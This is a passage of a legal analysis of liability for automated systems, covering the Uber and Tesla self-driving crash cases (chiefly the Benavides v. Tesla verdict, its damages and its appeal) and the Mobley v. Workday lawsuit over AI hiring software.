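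In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and that the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than 90 test cars off Arizona's roads, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor's office had found no basis for charging the company.

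### The Texas crash

On June 19, 2026, Michael Butler was making a DoorDash delivery in Katy, Texas, when his Model 3 went straight through a junction and into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. He told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode and that he had "passed out". On July 15, the NTSB published preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Full Self-Driving had been on, but data from the car indicated that Butler had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone.

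Prosecutors had already charged him with manslaughter. According to court records described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he never touched the brake, the car had no mechanical fault, and he had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Avila's family is suing him and Tesla, which they accuse of gross negligence and failure to warn.

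The pedal data is strong evidence that the software did not choose that speed. Nobody could establish that much in the Lee trial, where the two sides disagreed about whether Autopilot was on. Such a log can help a company avoid a long argument about its algorithm, and it can also show that a human is telling the truth.

The NTSB's data don't show why Butler's foot was on the pedal. A search for "too timid" suggests an impatient driver, but he had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system, and a person who loses consciousness can also press the pedal. The family might argue that a car with a camera facing the driver should not accept full throttle from an unresponsive driver on a residential street. Tesla could reply that drivers must always be able to override the software, because a car that ignores the accelerator would cause other crashes. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable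 cause when it released the data.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. In both, attention fell much more on the operators' mistakes than on the confusing systems they had to use.

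The idea doesn't fit the Texas crash if the pedal data fully explains it, because Butler then had more control than the software did. Huang and Banner also had physical control. Either could have braked, and each had several seconds in which an attentive driver would have seen the danger. The idea fits Hsu better, because a car that swerves suddenly beside a median gives even an alert driver very little time, yet jurors blamed distraction.

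Vasquez's case supports Elish in a different way. Tempe police concluded that Vasquez could have avoided the crash if she had been watching, so she wasn't a blameless scapegoat. But Uber had chosen to put one operator in the car instead of two, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB listed the company's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing causes, but only Vasquez was convicted.

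The opposing view is that the driver had the last clear chance to prevent the crash. The phrase comes from an old rule that let some careless plaintiffs recover damages when any carelessness would otherwise have barred recovery. In an English case from 1842, a man who left his donkey tied up in the road recovered its value because the driver of the wagon that hit it could have avoided it. Comparative fault has replaced the rule in most states, but the intuition behind it is still powerful. The argument is that drivers know the warnings, choose to look away and could prevent the crash by pressing a pedal. The Marquette article made the related factual claim that these crashes do not happen when drivers pay attention. Holding drivers responsible may also make others more careful. Experts saw the charges against Riad as a warning to people who rely on such systems, according to The Star's *As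 a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023).

That argument shows why a driver should bear a large share of the blame, but not why the maker should bear none. Crashes that attentive drivers prevent never reach a court, so we should expect the fatal ones to involve inattention. It matters more how many ordinary people can stay attentive for months to a system that rarely fails. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals start missing more of them within half an hour. A maker that knows this can foresee that some of its customers will miss their last chance to prevent a crash. The same problem arises when a company relies on a human to approve each of an AI agent's actions.

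Civil juries can divide the fault instead of choosing between the two views. In the 2025 Miami verdict against Tesla, jurors put 67% of it on a driver who had been reaching for his phone, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Criminal courts don't divide fault by percentage. Prosecutors must prove each defendant's guilt separately, and it is much easier to prove that one person looked away for a few seconds than that a company with hundreds of engineers was criminally careless. Elish's worry therefore seems better founded for prosecutions than for lawsuits, where the injured person can also sue the company.

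## Benavides v. Tesla: fault shared between driver and maker

In Benavides v. Tesla, a Miami jury put 67% of the fault on a driver who was reaching for his phone and 33% on Tesla. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Hsu, Huang and Banner cases, those in Benavides had no connection to the car. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit it. She died and he was severely injured. The jury returned its verdict on August 1, 2025, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, described it as the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

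On June 26, 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*. Tesla had asked for summary judgment, and both sides had filed Daubert motions, which ask a judge to keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury. Because Bloom had to read disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, her order is a reliable record only of the facts both sides accepted.

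### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought his Model S early in 2019, thinking its driver assistance would help on the 100-mile trip he made two or three times a week between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On the night of the crash he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road where people often walk or park at the roadside. Autopilot was steering. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62. The display showed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. The crash came 66 seconds later.

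In between, he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ends at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a message that gave no reason. The car ran through the junction and pushed the Tahoe into the couple.

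McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds away at 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign from 200 feet, a little over two seconds away, so an attentive driver would have had about five times as long to react as the software did.

The two sides disagreed about how much of Autopilot was still working. Both accepted that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the accelerator 20% of the way, and McGee never pressed it further. Tesla said that pressing the pedal had suspended automatic braking. The plaintiffs said the brakes should have worked anyway, and Bloom left the question to the jury.

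### Twenty-three strikeouts

Autopilot measured the force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel to check whether the driver was paying attention. If it detected too little force, it displayed warnings and then sounded a chime. After three warnings it shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout.

McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, roughly one per trip, and many came less than ten minutes apart. They did little to stop him because the car treated a shift into Park as the end of a drive. He would pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and turn Autopilot on again, which took two and a half minutes on average. He used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout.

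Tesla's software recorded all of this. The log supports Tesla's account of McGee as a driver who ignored every warning he got, but it also shows that Tesla had the information to see that the warnings were not working. Nothing in the order suggests that any employee had looked at his record. That probably matters less than it would if a human had been supervising him, since the software was already counting the strikeouts and could have done more in response.

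Alan Moore, an accident-reconstruction engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that each strikeout should have disabled Autopilot for a week. He reasoned that if McGee had then kept driving as before, his earlier strikeout that day would have left him without Autopilot on Card Sound Road. If McGee had cared about losing it, as his quick resets suggest, he would have paid more attention.

Tesla replied that a different penalty would have changed the timing of every strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available that night. Bloom called this persuasive, but she held that an expert does not have to be certain. She also gave little weight to Tesla's claim that there was no evidence that such suspensions would change behaviour, because Tesla had since introduced a similar policy.

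The plaintiffs couldn't show from the log that Autopilot made McGee more distracted than he would otherwise have been, because he drove so little without it that there was almost nothing to compare with. Moore had to infer this effect from the fact that a driver without lane-centring has to steer.

The dispute over data continued after the verdict. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla argued in its post-trial motion that evidence about the data had unfairly prejudiced the jury.

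### Geofencing and the 2017 recommendation

Tesla stated in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. These roads were its operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, pedestrians, sharp curves and no central divider, which put it plainly outside that domain, yet the car let McGee turn on Autosteer there. Moore and the plaintiffs' other main expert, Mary Cummings, who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, both called this a design defect.

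The fix is geofencing, in which the car uses its location to decide where a feature may operate. Tesla could have done this in 2019. Its cars already used GPS to identify the class of road and could restrict speed accordingly, and Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have limited Autopilot to its intended roads. Tesla already stopped drivers from using Autosteer with an unfastened seatbelt, an open door or the headlights off. Bloom cited these lockouts to show that Tesla did not leave safety entirely to the driver's discretion.

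The plaintiffs' main example of an alternative was Super Cruise, General Motors' highway-only system. Tesla answered that Super Cruise needed more safeguards because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. That is a fair argument about how closely to monitor drivers, but a weaker one about geofencing, because holding the wheel doesn't make the car better at handling cross traffic. Tesla also said that GM was the only maker with such a limit in 2019. Cummings also named Ford, but Ford didn't introduce its comparable system, BlueCruise, until 2021. One competitor's use of the limit is enough to show that it was feasible, though not that it was customary.

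The plaintiffs used GM's example mainly to rebut Tesla's claim that Autopilot was state of the art, and later to justify punitive damages. They did not strictly need it to prove a design defect. Florida's Supreme Court held in Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015) that a plaintiff can prove one by the consumer-expectation test alone, without showing a reasonable alternative design.

They also showed that Tesla had been advised to make the change. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2017 that makers of Level 2 systems restrict them to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. The Board sent the recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond. Tesla argued that the car-safety regulator, which unlike the Board can order recalls, later rejected the recommendations.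 Federal law bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits over the crash a report describes, but this report described a different crash.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's driver monitoring was inadequate because force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. The car detected McGee's hands on the wheel in the 20 seconds before the crash, so Tesla argued that any delay in its hands-off alerts was irrelevant. The plaintiffs replied that the wheel sensor could not catch a driver who had a hand on the wheel and his eyes on the floor, as McGee did, but a camera facing the driver could.

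The claim that the car should have braked was harder to prove. Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested 2019 models from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo, and Tesla offered the results to show that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. In one set of tests, a driver approached the side of a Tahoe at night at 60 mph and swerved about 141 feet short of it. In another, a robot drove at McGee's speed towards a black Tahoe behind a copy of the junction's signs and flashing light. Bloom excluded slow daytime tests as too unlike the crash but admitted the night tests. The plaintiffs objected that Harrington had left the cars' driver assistance off. She replied that this was a fair comparison if the jury decided McGee had overridden Autopilot.

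Moore testified that an alarm or braking when the car first detected the obstacles would have avoided the crash or greatly reduced its speed. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Harrington's layout puts the Tahoe about 137 feet beyond the stop sign, so it was about 340 feet away when the car detected the sign. A car needs about 160 feet to stop from 62 mph on a dry road, and it travels another 136 feet if the driver takes a second and a half to react. An alarm would barely have given McGee, who had his head down, enough room to stop.

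Geofencing was the plaintiffs' best theory because it did not require the car to recognise a dark SUV side-on at night and needed little new technology. Its main drawback was that attentive drivers who like using Autosteer on country roads would have lost it there.

### Why McGee was not the only cause

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash, and it had considerable evidence. McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving the car and that nothing had stopped him from braking. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. Cummings conceded that saying otherwise would be speculative.

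Bloom still refused to end the case. In Florida, as in California, the test is whether the defect was probably a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the main one. The plaintiffs argued that one person's carelessness does not excuse a maker that should have foreseen it, unless the carelessness is extraordinary or bizarre, and that looking away from the road while a car steers itself is neither. The regulator had concluded that Autopilot left drivers disengaged because it took over so much of the driving and its checks on their attention were weak.

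The concessions that helped Tesla most were about whether McGee would have dropped his phone and reached for it if he had been steering by hand. The plaintiffs' case depended more on what he would have done next. Someone steering by hand who bends down to the floor at 62 mph will usually look up within a second or two because the car starts to drift, but McGee's car stayed in its lane. Cummings said he trusted the car to pick up his slack, and McGee testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car.

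This is a good account of how overreliance on automation can cause harm, but the evidence that it happened to McGee was not overwhelming. Cummings had no study showing that Autopilot drivers reach for dropped objects more often than others. McGee had an obvious reason to want Tesla to share the blame. Moore admitted that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from speeding. These doubts probably help explain why the jury put twice as much fault on the driver as on Tesla.

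### Marketing, messages and an unread manual

Florida law does not require a maker to warn of an obvious danger. Tesla's lawyers told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida that every licensed driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She held that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious, largely because of what Tesla had told the public.

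The plaintiffs pointed to the name "Autopilot" and to a Tesla commercial with a caption that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming. Two days before the Key Largo crash, Elon Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself.

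There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he said that Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy the car. This didn't matter for the duty to warn, because whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would know, not on what one buyer had heard. A company that spends years telling people its product can handle a danger will therefore have trouble arguing that everyone knew it couldn't. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested before the trial that jurors might be more willing to blame the designers of a product sold as the start of an autonomous future.

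Tesla also argued that McGee knew the danger. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and would not stop at signs or red lights. But he also called Autopilot a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but trusts the first mate to steer. On that view, McGee's admission that he was responsible did not establish what he thought the car could do.

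The next question was whether Tesla's warnings were adequate. McGee's car displayed the same hands-on-the-wheel message as Banner's each time he turned on Autosteer. Bloom classed these messages as instructions rather than warnings. In Florida, a warning has to tell people what may happen if they disobey, such as serious injury or death. A driver can see "keep your hands on the wheel" several hundred times without learning whether the car will brake for a parked SUV.

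Tesla's manual did warn that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle only partly in the lane, especially above 50 mph, and that relying on it could lead to death. Bloom wrote that these warnings appeared clear and accurate. But McGee had never read them. In Florida, that would usually end a failure-to-warn claim, because better wording would not have helped someone who read none of it.

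There is an exception if the maker is to blame for the user's failure to read the warning. Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen. Cummings testified that it was hard to access there and that Tesla could not be sure drivers saw it. Bloom left the question to the jury, relying partly on an earlier case about a two-person vehicle whose warning was placed where only the driver could easily see it. This is probably the weakest part of her order, because McGee knew that a manual existed and Bloom cited no evidence that he had tried to open it and given up.

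### Claims that failed

The plaintiffs' manufacturing-defect claim failed because they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. They argued that Bloom should let it proceed because experts had not yet settled how to classify mistakes in AI software. She called that argument "specious".

Their claim of negligent misrepresentation failed too. Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. If anyone had, it was McGee. A bystander therefore can't recover directly for misleading marketing, but can use it to help prove that a danger was not obvious, that consumers expected more of the product, or that the maker deserves punishment.

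Bloom also excluded Moore's opinions that Tesla had trained buyers badly and that selling "beta" software was itself a defect, because he had not explained either opinion. She let Cummings testify about training.

Tesla's most important loss was on punitive damages. It relied on Banner, in which a Florida appeals court had refused them four months earlier. Bloom did not follow that ruling because the Banner court had considered whether the estate could add the claim to its complaint, before the evidence was as well developed, and because the record in her case included more about what Tesla had known and could have done, and what other makers had done. She held that, given the 2017 recommendation and Tesla's ability to geofence, a jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had left the problem alone so that its cars would collect more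 driving data.

### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. That included $59 million for the pain and suffering of Benavides' parents, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025). The remaining $70 million was for Angulo.

Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owes only its own share of that compensation:

- For the Benavides estate, 33% of $59 million is about $19.5 million.
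- For Angulo, 33% of $70 million is $23.1 million.
- Together that makes $42.57 million.

McGee's share would be $86.43 million. He had already settled with both plaintiffs, and few individuals could pay anything close to that. The plaintiffs will therefore probably never receive most of their compensatory damages, though the punitive damages could make up for the shortfall.

The $200 million in punitive damages is against Tesla alone. Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times "the amount of compensatory damages awarded to each claimant", and the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to multiply. Bloom used the full $129 million, for a cap of $387 million, which leaves the award intact. Tesla uses only its own share, which would make the cap $127.71 million. Florida also makes an exception for conduct motivated solely by unreasonable financial gain, but the plaintiffs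 gave up that argument at a hearing, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that supports Tesla's appeal.

The Supreme Court has held that the U.S. Constitution sets a separate limit, barring grossly excessive punitive awards, and that when compensatory damages are already large, the limit on punitive damages may be an equal amount. The table shows what Tesla would owe under each reading.

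| Reading | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Cap based on all compensation (Bloom) | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap based on Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Constitutional limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |

Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). Refusing will save Tesla money only if the appeals court removes nearly all of the punitive damages, cuts the compensation sharply or overturns the finding of liability.

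The best precedent for Tesla's reading of the cap is Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco (2023). A jury had set compensation at $300,000, found the tobacco company half responsible and awarded $16 million in punitive damages. Florida's Supreme Court compared the $16 million with the company's $150,000 share. The punitive award was far more than three times either the full compensation or the company's share, so the plaintiffs have some basis to argue that the court didn't need to choose between them. But the Washington Legal Foundation says the court rejected the same argument the plaintiffs are making.

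*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) illustrates the problem with basing the punitive damages cap on the full loss. A company only 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Basing the cap on the company's share also has a drawback. If a maker's misconduct consists of encouraging drivers to be careless, greater carelessness would increase the drivers' share of the fault and so lower the cap on the maker's punishment. Still, the plaintiffs' position on the cap seems harder to defend, since Florida's highest court has already made the comparison in the way Tesla wants.

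### The appeal

Tesla filed a motion on August 29, 2025, asking Bloom to overturn the verdict. Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause, that it had no duty to warn, and that jurors should not have heard Musk's statements or evidence about other crashes, which it said were not similar enough. It also asked her to cut the compensation from $129 million to no more than $69 million, which would reduce its share to about $23 million. Bloom refused on February 20, 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

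Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9.

The Chamber of Commerce, joined by two other business groups and NetChoice, the trade association from the Moody case, made the best general argument against liability. The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed geofencing, cameras facing the driver and better automatic braking because it had Autopilot, not that every 2019 car needed them. Tesla could therefore have reduced its legal risk by selling the car without driver assistance, even though the regulator thinks driver assistance could save thousands of lives. The Chamber called this an "innovation tax". It also warned that jurors find it hard to judge a 2019 design without being influenced by what later became normal.

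On the first point, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot changed how McGee drove, so the car needed safeguards that an ordinary car does not. The Chamber compared Autopilot to a seat belt, which people can also misuse, but a seat belt does not take over part of the driver's job. The evidence that driver assistance saves lives also helps Tesla less than it seems to, because the category includes features such as emergency braking. It doesn't follow that Autosteer makes a rural road with cross traffic safer, and Tesla told owners not to use it there.

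Hindsight is a problem in such cases, but probably not in this one, because GM was already selling Super Cruise and the Safety Board had already made its recommendation about two years before the crash. The Chamber's objection to more warnings is stronger. Drivers already skip most warnings, and an extra page about the dangers of looking away would not have reached someone who never opened the manual.

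The Washington Legal Foundation addressed only punitive damages. It argued that Florida law rules them out if any of three things is true:

- The maker complied with industry standards.
- The maker took steps to reduce the risk.
- Someone else was mainly to blame.

It said that all three were true of Tesla, which had studied driver engagement and kept refining its warnings.

Tesla's strongest argument is that it complied with industry standards, since Florida's Supreme Court has twice relied on compliance in rejecting punitive damages, once over a car's fuel tank and once over a drug. But the standard here was guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which leaves it to the driver to decide when to use a Level 2 system. Complying with it is therefore weak evidence that Tesla took care over where drivers could turn Autopilot on. Bloom held that compliance is evidence of a sound design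 but does not prove it.

Tesla also did not take the two steps that the Safety Board had recommended. The jury had already taken McGee's larger share of the fault into account in the compensation. Whether that share should also protect Tesla from punishment depends on how bad Tesla's own conduct was. The plaintiffs say it was bad enough to punish, because Tesla knew from 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot. Their lawyer, Adam Boumel, said after the February ruling that Tesla had put the system on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe".

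The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful inventions. They asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. A bill to limit makers' liability for driver assistance had died in the Florida legislature in March.

Punitive damages seem to be the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Federal judges applying Florida law normally follow the state's appeals courts unless they have reason to think its Supreme Court would disagree, so Banner carries a good deal of weight. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that Banner's estate asked for punitive damages only after discovery was complete, which undercuts Bloom's first reason for distinguishing the case. Her second reason, the stronger evidence of what Tesla knew and could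 have done, is better. The Eleventh Circuit would have to decide whether that evidence shows conduct close to manslaughter, which would be a lot to infer from Tesla's failure to take advice.

The finding of liability looks safer, because appeals judges rarely overturn a jury's view of what caused a crash. But Tesla has one argument that could undo it without anyone deciding that McGee was the sole cause. It says it deserves a new trial if even one of the theories the jury heard lacks enough evidence. If the judges accept that argument and reject the ruling on the unread manual, for example, the plaintiffs might have to retry the case on geofencing and driver monitoring.

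The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending and records no argument or decision since the July briefs. Florida state courts will not have to follow the Eleventh Circuit's ruling.

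## Mobley v. Workday and Moffatt v. Air Canada: software that acts for a company

Tesla built Autopilot and sold it directly to drivers, so the Miami jury had only the maker and the driver to consider. Meta and Google likewise run the feeds they build. Many AI agents will instead reach people through a deployer, like the building manager in the flooded-shop example. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in San Francisco is deciding whether a software supplier is liable for what its product does on its customers' behalf. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal had to decide whether a company is liable for what its own chatbot tells the public.

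### A hundred applications

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Its customers reportedly include two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without getting any of them. One matched the contract job he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

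The surviving part of Mobley's case rests on disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately shuts out a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a program rates 30 of every 100 white applicants as good matches but only 18 of every 100 Black applicants. The second rate is 60% of the first, and federal guidelines generally treat anything below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. The plaintiff must also identify the practice and show that it caused the gap. The defendant can still win by showing, for instance, that the practice measures something the job requires.

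Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from employers' existing workforces and picked up their biases. He says his résumé indicated his race and age without stating them, because it lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That would be a good defense against a claim of deliberate discrimination, but a program can produce a disparate impact through details that correlate with those traits.

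Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. She thought one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reported.

### The vendor as the employers' agent

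Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that the federal discrimination statutes did not cover it. Those statutes apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 12, 2024), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that an outside company can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the work of rejecting applicants or moving them on to an interview.

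Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés in an office. In a 1982 case, a federal appeals court had held an outside administrator of retirement benefits liable because its mortality tables led to lower payments for women. Under Workday's argument, she wrote, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

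Most software vendors would still be safe from this kind of liability. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program took no part in deciding whom to hire. The same goes for the email service that delivers the rejections. Vendors face more legal risk when their products make more of the decisions, so vendors of AI agents are among the most exposed.

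Lin's best argument came from a hypothetical she put to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The lawyer accepted that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Nobody would then be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the vendor counted as an agent. A deployer usually can't see inside the model it has bought, so the same gap in liability could arise wherever a rule depends on what the deployer knew.

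One step in Lin's reasoning is awkward. In ordinary agency law, the principal, the party for whom the agent acts, has a right to control the agent, but Lin relied on nearly the reverse. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in 1993 that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these statutes, partly because employers control their staff closely enough to stop them discriminating. She distinguished that case because nobody alleged such tight control over Workday. Her test depends on what job the customer handed over, and a court that required control might decide differently. The Ninth Circuit has not reviewed her ruling. The ruling also interprets the word "agent" in discrimination statutes, which do not cover losses like those of a shopkeeper with a flooded stockroom.

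### Theories that failed

Mobley also argued that Workday was an employment agency, a category the statutes regulate separately. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces them, filed a brief supporting that theory, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Lin rejected it because an employment agency "procures", or finds, workers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself and decided to apply before he encountered Workday's software.

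Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because he alleged at most that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing a policy's effects is not the same as intending them.

Mobley also accused Workday of aiding and abetting its customers' discrimination under California law. That claim required an employer that had discriminated and a vendor that knew about it, and Mobley had identified neither. The Taamneh plaintiffs had a similar problem with their aiding-and-abetting claim. Lin did not decide whether Workday was an "indirect employer" on the theory that it interfered with applicants' access to jobs.

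Proving disparate impact does not require showing what anyone at Workday knew or wanted, which is largely why that claim is still alive.

### A nationwide group

On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims may join if they choose. The group covers applicants aged 40 and over who, since September 24, 2020, have applied through Workday's platform and been "denied employment recommendations". In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she defined that phrase to require three things:

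- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday's system rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday argued that the group had no members because its software recommends nobody and the employer always decides. Lin disagreed. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares a résumé with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought an applicant whose "low" score went to an employer could belong to the group even if a human then made the decision. Her test is whether the software took part in the decision, so having a person click "approve" may not protect developers.

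Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that notices could go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice. But the standard at this stage is low, and the order's only direct effect was to let lawyers notify possible members.

That July she refused to exclude people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a tool Workday acquired in 2024 after Mobley had sued (Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025)). Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join the lawsuit (KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*), and more than 15,000 did.

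### The disputes of 2026

In 2026, Workday argued that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuit appeals courts have accepted that argument. AARP, which represents older Americans, filed a brief supporting the applicants (Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). On March 6, Judge Lin ruled for the applicants, relying partly on the EEOC's longstanding reading of the statute, HR Dive reported.

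Heather Bussing, who writes about employment law, summed up the order as "not much, carry on" (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). That fairly describes its immediate effect, but the whole 15,000-member group depends on this point, and the Ninth Circuit could one day side with the other two courts. In early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point now, because an early appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation" (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026)). Like Meta, Workday must keep paying to defend a case that it may later win on a legal question.

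Also in March, Lin dismissed claims under California's discrimination law and a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend both. They amended them on March 27, and on June 22 she let both go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the new complaint tied the screening to California by alleging that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin rejected Workday's argument that an agent's liability must depend on its customers' liability. She followed a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, Raines v. U.S. Healthworks, which makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own part in the hiring, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove a case against each employer first. She dismissed a late claim of bias against Asian Americans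 and another about Workday's hiring of its own staff.

The federal government has meanwhile changed its position. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The order does not stop private plaintiffs such as Mobley from suing on that basis.

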